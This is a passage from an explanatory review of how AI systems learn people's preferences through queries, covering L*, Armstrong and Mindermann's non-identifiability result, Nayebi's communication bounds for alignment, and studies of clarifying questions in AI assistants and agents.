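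Each question compares outfits that differ in one item, because people find it hard to compare options that differ in many ways. Koriche and Zanuttini prove that no learner can efficiently identify all conditional preference networks from corrections alone, so the robot must also ask questions.

In both methods, a person can answer the whole-hypothesis check because the learner turns its hypothesis into one recommendation. Someone who could not verify a preference network can still tell whether an outfit is right for tonight. The methods concern single choices rather than histories, but a robot could propose a plan in the same way.

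The check provides less certainty than a true equivalence query because it never shows that the network in Susan's robot is correct, only that the robot will make at most eight mistakes. That is acceptable for clothes, but even one mistake may be too many for an AI system that could do irreversible harm, unless someone reviews each plan before the system acts.

### Interpreting behaviour and reaching agreement

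Other theoretical results identify obstacles that have little to do with the number of questions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a system that already knows what a person would do in every situation. The system still has to separate what the person wants from how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent these as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour. The same behaviour fits very different combinations:

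- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always chooses the best immediate action.
- The person wants the opposite, and always chooses the worst immediate action.
- The person wants nothing in particular, and would behave this way whatever the reward.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Each of these combinations is hardly more complicated than a description of the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic account of someone's goals, biases and mistakes is more complicated. Reversing both the goals and the planner in that account gives another explanation of about the same complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as semi-formal because the simplicity of an explanation depends on the programming language used to express it.

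A query bound gives a number of answers after which the learner knows the intention. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, no amount of observation is enough. Query learning avoids the problem by assuming that "no" means the history is unacceptable. If the learner treated "no" as just another piece of behaviour, an owner who rejected *ppd* might want a second pickup and always say the opposite of what they mean. Assuming otherwise is reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and further questions of the same kind cannot confirm it.

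Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how long people and AI systems need to coordinate. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), *N* participants exchange messages about *M* objectives. They start with different information and perhaps different prior beliefs. For each objective, they have to reach nearly the same expected score, to within a tolerance ε, with high probability. Nayebi proves that some cases require on the order of

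*MN*² log(1/ε)

bits of communication, however rational the participants are and whatever method they use.

For one person, one AI system, five objectives and a tolerance of 1%, this expression is about 133, up to an unspecified constant factor. It becomes prohibitively large only with very many objectives or participants. Nayebi therefore concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives.

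In query learning, the teacher knows the rule from the start, and Angluin's learner must learn it exactly. Nayebi's participants need matching estimates, and all of them may revise their beliefs, so they could agree and still be wrong.

Nayebi's general method also makes no use of patterns across situations. If the participants start with different prior beliefs, the method may need a number of messages proportional to the number of possible situations. L\* needs only a few questions about the delivery robot, because three states are enough to judge every history.

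Both approaches have difficulty with rare cases. Nayebi shows that when a system sees only a limited sample of many possible situations, the sample tends to miss rare ones with severe consequences. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical cases instead of covering all situations evenly.

### AI systems that ask clarifying questions

Research on AI systems that ask questions in ordinary language builds on work such as *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), which found that five minutes of interaction with a language model often revealed more about people's preferences than their own written instructions did.

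More recent systems ask only a few questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from bug reports, the proportion of bugs that an AI agent could fix fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. When they let GPT-5 ask questions before the agent started work, it asked an average of 5.1, and the agent fixed about 37% of the bugs. A much smaller model, trained to ask relevant and answerable questions, achieved the same result with an average of 3.0. This was 88% of the success rate with complete reports. Asking more questions often didn't improve the results further and sometimes made them worse, partly because it gave the agent irrelevant information.

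*If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) tests an assistant that answers questions about data from continuous glucose monitors, which track blood sugar in people with diabetes. On 63 ambiguous questions for each of four people, one round of clarification improved the accuracy of the reported values by an average of 4.3 percentage points. It also raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, by 5.5 points. For one person, however, clarification sometimes seemed to narrow the question too much.

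In both studies, a language model or other software played the user, so the results do not show how well people would answer. The systems also had to complete only one task at a time. Three questions can be enough to fix a fault without coming close to identifying everything the user would accept.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how questions affected 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half received recommendations straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences for each decision. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

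People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. But they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had just asked about. The recommendations also used their answers, so some of the effect may come from better personalisation rather than from the questions themselves.

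This is a problem for learners that ask people about cases and also ask them to check the result. The bounds for L\* assume that answering membership queries doesn't affect how well a person answers equivalence queries. In this experiment, answering just two questions made people review less carefully.

There is little evidence on when people tire of answering questions. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) surveyed 12 heavy users of language models about their frustrations. They complained about retyping the same constraints, searching long answers for the one line that mattered, and asking follow-up questions because they could not decide. Being asked too many questions was not among the main themes. In the study by Wilde and colleagues, people made up to 20 choices, but the researchers set that limit in advance, so the study does not show when people would have wanted to stop. The limit is also far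 below the 373 membership queries that L\* may need for an intention with ten states and three events.
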